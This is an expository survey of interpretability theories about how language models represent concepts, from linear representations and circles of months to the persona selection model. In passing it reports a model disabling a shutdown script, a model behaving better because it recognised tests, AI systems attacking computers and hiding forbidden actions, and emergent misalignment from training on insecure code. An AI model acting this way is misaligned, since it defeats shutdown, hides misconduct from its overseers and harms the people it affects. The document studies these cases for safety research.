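A language model predicts a word from all the text before it, so a theory of word pairs may not apply. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to this task and derives concepts from the main patterns of variation in the training data. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from hidden yes-or-no concepts. For example, the opening "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word names a royal but leaves the person's sex open, so the word could be "king" or "queen".

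If the odds of a male word against a female one were the same in every context that leaves sex open, the model would need the same score gap between "king" and "queen" as between "man" and "woman". The differences between the two pairs of word vectors would then have to be parallel, except for any part that doesn't affect scores in those contexts. Real text rarely has such uniform odds, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent, the standard training method of repeated small corrections.

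Some contexts settle the word's sex and make the wrong word practically impossible. A model cannot output a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the right word's score and the wrong word's. Suppose "queen" minus "king" starts at (0, 1) and "woman" minus "man" starts in the opposite direction, at (0, −1). If the contexts that call for a female word all have the activation (1, 0), every correction adds some multiple of (1, 0) to both differences. Once these corrections add up to (10, 0), the differences are (10, 1) and (10, −1), only about 11 degrees apart. But the corrections shrink as the predictions improve. With the simplified loss that Jiang and colleagues use and a step size of 1, reaching this point would take about 22,000 steps.

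Gradient descent also tends to align the directions for words with those for contexts. Jiang and colleagues argue that this alignment is why the directions for unrelated concepts are often nearly at right angles in a model's original coordinates. Park and colleagues showed that the probabilities alone do not require these right angles.

The proofs make the strong assumption that each word reveals the value of every concept, and the theorems about gradient descent cover only a simplified part of the training task. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the word differences for a given concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, directions from translated passages matched those from related word pairs better than those from unrelated pairs, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

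Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer one reason why alignment stays imperfect. They study a simple network that learns about shape and colour. If the step from circle to square is the same for red and blue things, its cosine across the two colours is 1. It falls below 1 if the data contain an interaction, meaning a signal that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of this interaction divided by the strength of shape, measured once in the network's inputs and once in the outputs it has to learn. After training,

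cosine = (1 − √(νᵢₙ × νₒᵤₜ)) / (1 + √(νᵢₙ × νₒᵤₜ))

If both ratios are 0.25, the cosine is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. If either ratio is zero, the cosine is 1. The formula holds for a network without the nonlinear functions that neurons normally apply to their sums. Yang and colleagues also prove that two common kinds of nonlinear function weaken the alignment, and they found evidence of this in the language model Gemma 4. Their result suggests that how well a single direction fits a concept depends on how much the concept's effect on the text changes with context.

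### Four seasons on a circle

A concept with more than two values can produce other shapes. Suppose the names of the seasons co-occur with these strengths:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

To compress the table, we look for lists of four numbers that the table only multiplies by a single number. Such a list is called an eigenvector, and the number it is multiplied by is its eigenvalue. Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives winter 1 and summer −1. We multiply each row of the table by this list, entry by entry, and add up the products. The winter row gives 1, the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the summer row gives −1 and the autumn row gives 0. The result is the same list, so its eigenvalue is 1. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) also has the eigenvalue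 1. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 2 because the table doubles it, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has the eigenvalue 0 because the table turns it into zeros.

Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every season, once we scale it to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) gives all four seasons the same coordinate, 0.71, so it doesn't separate them. The two lists with eigenvalue 1 give

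winter (0.71, 0)  spring (0, 0.71)  summer (−0.71, 0)  autumn (0, −0.71)

These are four evenly spaced points on a circle. Together with the shared coordinate, they reproduce the table exactly. For winter and spring, the shared coordinate contributes 0.5 to the dot product and the circle contributes 0, for a total of 0.5. For winter and summer, the contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0.

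The circle comes from a symmetry. The strength of each pair depends only on how far apart the two seasons are, so shifting every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same thing happens for any evenly spaced, cyclical set of words. Twelve months give additional coordinates, which complete two or more cycles a year. In the pattern that fits real text, these faster coordinates are weaker, so a plot of the two strongest coordinates shows a plain circle and the others add ripples. Years have a beginning and an end, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. For places, the strongest coordinates change gradually across the map, which explains why Gurnee and Tegmark could read latitude and longitude with a linear probe.

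### Testing the symmetry in text and in models

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that how often two months, or two years, appeared together depended mainly on the time between them. They fitted a simple curve to these counts and used it to calculate what the representations should look like. The predicted circle of months and open curve of years closely resembled those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. For American states, the predicted gradients across the map appeared in word vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma.

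This part of the theory explains the circles and curves that other researchers had already seen in language models. It also led to new predictions, which Karkada and colleagues tested on word vectors. For example, a linear probe's squared error in reading a year should halve when the number of coordinates doubles, while a probe for places on a map should need four times as many coordinates to halve its error. The error for years fell as predicted.

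Karkada and colleagues removed the apparent cause of the circle by resetting the co-occurrences between months to what chance would produce, so the table no longer contained any direct information about their order. Surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common near some months than others, and they carry the same information about the time of year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This makes the explanation more convincing, because a circle that depended only on the months' own pairings would have disappeared. It also shows why one can't understand a concept's representation from a few related words alone.

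Some exceptions come from English, history or an engineering choice, and do not follow from the symmetry. "May" is out of place among the word vectors for months because it is also a verb. The years of the two world wars make kinks in the curve because so many articles discuss them. Gemma splits years into digits, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

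The co-occurrence theory bases its predictions on pairs of words, while another theory starts from what any good predictor needs to keep track of. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study sequences from processes with hidden states. One such process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats these three steps forever. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which step comes next. A belief state is the list of probabilities that each step is next.

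At the start, each step has a probability of ⅓. Suppose the reader sees a 1. The probability of being at the step that always produces 1 and seeing a 1 is ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. For the random step, it is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. The 1 is therefore twice as likely to have come from the step that always produces 1, so the next step is the random one with a probability of ⅔ and the one that always produces 0 with a probability of ⅓. If the reader then sees another 1, it must have come from the random step, so the next digit has to be 0.

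The general rule multiplies the old belief η by a table *T* for the observed token *x* and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new η = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾)

A belief contains more than a prediction of the next token. After the digits 01, the reader knows that a random digit comes next, followed by a 0. At the start, a 0 and a 1 are also equally likely to come next, but the reader knows nothing about the digit after that. A network trained to predict one token at a time could represent both situations identically. Shai and colleagues predicted that it would represent them differently, because they lead to different beliefs later.

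With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and found a linear map from its activations, each a list of 64 numbers, to the triangle that reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. Three small tables and the rule for updating beliefs generate the fractal, so this is another case where activations that look tangled have a short description.

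A second process produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The final layer did not contain the full map of beliefs, but the activations of all layers combined did. Differences between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances within the network's representation, compared with 31% for differences between next-token predictions. The process also tests the limits of co-occurrence, because any two of its digits are statistically unrelated and a table of how often pairs occur together would therefore contain no structure. The network still learned the structure that belief updating predicts.

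These experiments rely on probes, which may find information that the network doesn't use, and on processes that the researchers wrote themselves. Nobody has a list of the hidden states of English or the tables that link them, and a complete list would be enormous. Ten independent yes-or-no facts have 1,024 joint states, so a belief about all of them together would take 1,023 numbers, while a separate belief about each fact would take only ten in total. The title of a 2026 follow-up by Shai and others, *Transformers learn factored representations*, which Karkada and colleagues cite, suggests that transformers keep separate beliefs.

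### From shapes to computations

The clearest predictions concern months, years and places, which have natural distances between them. Justice, irony and promises have no obvious distances between them, and no symmetry that would let a theorist calculate their arrangement by hand. A computer can still find the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table without any symmetry, but the table for the 25,000 words that Karkada and colleagues used has 625 million entries. The principle that vectors follow co-occurrence is short, but applying it to most words requires a table about as long as a language model's list of weights.

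Karkada and colleagues name hierarchies of concepts as another gap, although *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* has begun to address it. Karkada and colleagues also point out that a language model adapts its representations to the context. If a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. A table of average co-occurrences can't explain this change.

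Some representations depend on the context alone. The addresses that Zhou found for facts in a list follow the order in which the text states them, regardless of what the words mean. When Zhou calculated similar vectors from the question without the facts, they never led a model to the intended answer. Vectors calculated from only a list of the names led to the intended answer at most 3.9% of the time. A theory of these addresses would have to start from what answering questions requires, as the belief theory starts from prediction.

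Correctly predicting a shape does not show how the model uses it. A circle of months is compatible with adding by rotation, as the small network for clock arithmetic does, but also with converting a month to a number, adding, and converting the answer back. *Arithmetic in the wild* (2026) states in its subtitle that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. No one could have predicted from co-occurrence which of these methods to expect. The belief theory goes further, since it specifies what the result of each update should be. But its rule takes one token at a time, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel and has only a fixed number of layers in which to reach the same belief. Researchers still have to trace the circuit to find out how it does so.

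## How complete a general account has been achieved

Researchers can explain why language models represent the months in a circle and how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but nobody has combined such explanations into an account of a whole model. People also disagree about what kind of account to look for, since one can describe the same system by its task, its procedures or its parts.

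### Three levels of explanation

In a 1982 book, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that any system that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers which representations it uses and what it does with them, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its algorithm combines an estimate near 92 with a stored fact about final digits, and its implementation is the weights and the chips that multiply them. A child who writes the numbers in columns and carries the one computes the same sum with a different algorithm. The child could also follow Claude's algorithm on paper, which would change only the implementation. So the algorithm can't be identified from the task alone or from the machinery alone.

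Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, applies Marr's levels to language models and concludes that we lack an account of the middle one, the algorithm. The task, predicting the next token, is clear enough, and so is the machinery. Calling a model a pattern-matching engine describes the task correctly but leaves out the algorithm. Kelly compares this to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the valley.

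Existing accounts fall short in different ways, according to Kelly. Those based on the training task explain some failures well, such as a tendency to give likely answers instead of accurate ones, but they don't predict which structures will form inside the model. Those based on circuits describe such structures. One of the most detailed covers 26 attention heads, in seven groups with different roles, that GPT-2 Small uses to identify the recipient in a sentence about giving. But a full catalogue of circuits would not be a theory of the model, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. Accounts that borrow terms from psychology, such as "reasoning" and "planning", describe the whole system but have trouble explaining why its performance can drop sharply when only the surface details of a problem change.

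Kelly traces the gap to the way companies make these models. If a conventional program misbehaves, its engineers can go back to the decisions behind it, but nobody decided what a language model's weights should represent. Kelly proposes "representational compression" as the missing level. On this view, training preserves patterns that recur across many texts but loses the link between a statement and the particular evidence for it. A model can therefore write a correctly formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist.

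This observation about what models lose is useful, but it isn't an algorithm in Marr's sense because it specifies no representations or steps. Kelly doesn't claim to have completed the theory. The paper's precedent is Sadi Carnot, who showed what a theory of heat engines would have to explain before physicists could explain it.

There may also be no single algorithm, since the middle level could be a long list of procedures that share a few operations. The task is also less clear than Kelly assumes, because chatbots are later trained on people's ratings, and "predict the next token" does not fully describe what that training rewards.

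### What a good account has to do

A general account should be far shorter than the weights, predict behaviour in untested situations, remain accurate when tested by interventions on the model, and cover most of what the model does. The account of the small network that adds numbers on a clock meets all four criteria well, but no account of a language model does nearly as well.

One reason is that brevity and completeness conflict. Suppose a language has 1,000 verbs, and 900 of them form the past tense with "-ed". One line can state the rule for those 900, but the other 100 need a line each, so a complete account has 101 lines. Stored facts in a language model are like the irregular verbs. A short account has to leave them out and describe only how the model looks them up.

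An account can also predict behaviour well without describing any mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and obey. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Their explanation fits in one sentence and passed a fair test, but it covers only one situation and does not involve activations.

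When researchers disable one component of a model, later components may compensate, so the output hardly changes. This makes interventions harder to interpret, because a correct description of what the component normally does can fail this kind of test. To pass, the account would also have to describe how the later components compensate, which would make it longer.

### Two leading teams change their aims

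Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before these systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Two of the field's leading teams have since moved away from trying to understand those workings completely.

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made towards it. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged mostly by how accurately a dictionary could rebuild a model's activations from a few items at a time. The error shrank but showed no sign of disappearing, and they did not know how small it had to be for a dictionary to count as an understanding of the model. They also list superposition,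 especially across layers, and self-repair among the obstacles.

Language models now write long chains of reasoning, choose each token partly at random, run other programs and read the results. An explanation of one pass through a model's layers therefore covers a shrinking share of what the model does.

Meanwhile, simple tools were proving useful. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda, Engels and colleagues take this as evidence that people can do important safety work with a very incomplete understanding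 of a model. Their team now starts from a practical problem and tries the simplest methods first.

They don't rule out that full reverse engineering would succeed with more time and money, and call it one bet among several. But Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

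Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. For years it had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and descriptions of models at different levels of abstraction. Fully explaining the mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better.

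Most of Lindsey's other reasons are about urgency. Developers check models for bad behavior partly by reading what they write as they reason, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

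Neither team has shown that a general account is impossible. A team that needs results within 18 months would be right to postpone a project that might take ten years, even one it expected to succeed. The teams' lack of progress is better evidence than their decision to postpone, because few people have had as much access to large models as they have. But it is evidence about the methods they tried, in particular dictionaries. It does not show that the mechanisms have no short description, which is what Wolfram's argument from irreducibility would imply.

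### The case for full understanding

In October 2026, between the two announcements, Cammarata became much more optimistic. If neurons are already legible, researchers can study the network directly instead of through an imperfect dictionary, while AI agents run experiments on a large scale. Cammarata calls the redesigned InceptionV1 "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand".

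If Cammarata is right about language models, two of the DeepMind team's obstacles, superposition and the dictionaries' errors, matter much less. Self-repair and long chains of reasoning would remain obstacles. InceptionV1 avoids the problem of long chains of reasoning because it classifies a picture in one pass. Legible neurons would also give us only Kelly's parts list, without the theory of the engine.

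Other researchers still pursue the older goal. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time workers and lists Olah, Sharkey and Bushnaq among them.

Some critics of the DeepMind team think its way of choosing projects discourages deep science. One commenter on the team's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and asked readers to imagine them considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since discoveries like Newton's may matter more for a general account even if they are rarer than small improvements.

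*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler ones at a task, they select for task performance and may lose the work that produced understanding. The post adds that natural language autoencoders can fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may include invented details.

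The complaint applies less well to tasks that test understanding directly, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues also recommend. One of their examples is a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin on what a model gains from training in step-by-step reasoning. They noticed that the trained model differed from the original mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over earlier work. Perhaps the original model could already do this, but not at the right times. To test the idea, they had the original model write the text and used the trained model only to determine when the original should go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

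This comes closer to a general account than most circuits do, because a claim about when models use their abilities could apply to many tasks. But it doesn't explain how a model finds its mistake once it goes back.

### Describing a chatbot by its character

Anthropic's researchers have also proposed an account at the level of psychology in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They argue that to predict how a story or forum argument continues, a model needs some representation of what the people in it want and believe, so it learns to simulate many characters, which they call personas. Further training on conversations then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. On this account, someone talking to a chatbot is mostly dealing with the Assistant, and the language model is more like the author who writes the Assistant's lines.

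The theory gives a simple way to predict the effects of training. Training the Assistant to give a particular answer to a question should make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws when users had asked for ordinary code. The models then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so this result is less puzzling if training teaches more than coding habits. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code, because a helpful person might well comply with such a request. In a related experiment, models trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth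 century.

Researchers knew these results before Marks and colleagues published their paper, so a theory that fits them has not yet passed a hard test. But the theory does make predictions that people can test. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to keep its instructions secret could train it either to deny knowing them or to say that it can't reveal them. The first answer is a lie, so the theory predicts that training the chatbot to give it would make the chatbot more willing to lie about other things.

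There is also evidence from inside the models. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a dictionary item that strongly controlled the kind of misbehaviour Betley had seen. The same item was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have drawn on something the model already had. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It exists before the model is trained on conversations, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that representations carried over from earlier training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make such cases look more typical than they are.

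Other results fit less well. Lindsey writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, whereas a change of character should show up nearly everywhere. The model may have inferred a character who behaves well only in those contexts, but a theory that allows this could explain almost any result after the fact.

Chatbots also make mistakes that no sensible character would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and changed its answer again. Marks and colleagues think that in such cases the language model is trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. They compare it to a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. The sentence would count against the idea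 that the author was portraying a character only if it served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. This explanation is plausible for a slip in arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any odd behaviour can be attributed to the model's limited ability.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. The language model might have goals of its own and play the Assistant only while doing so serves them. It might have no goals and work like a computer running a simulation. Or training might add a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a company trains a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, for example, the model could portray a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it could usually portray Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge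 ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest but would still mislead the user. The answers could be identical in both cases, so researchers would have to look inside the model to tell which was happening.

The Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to set a maths problem if a coin came up heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model as it was before conversation training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The experiment can't show whether the model itself acquired the Assistant's preferences or the Assistant's traits carried over into the model's portrayal of the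 user.

The theory could also become less accurate. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training by trial and error will give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. However, they had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew considerably.

The theory explains much less outside conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Even within a conversation, the theory assumes that the model can write as a person would. It does not explain how the model keeps track of who eats what or finds the capital of Texas. A semantic grammar would belong to this unexplained part, because the model's sentences have to make sense whether it is playing a villain or a helpful assistant.
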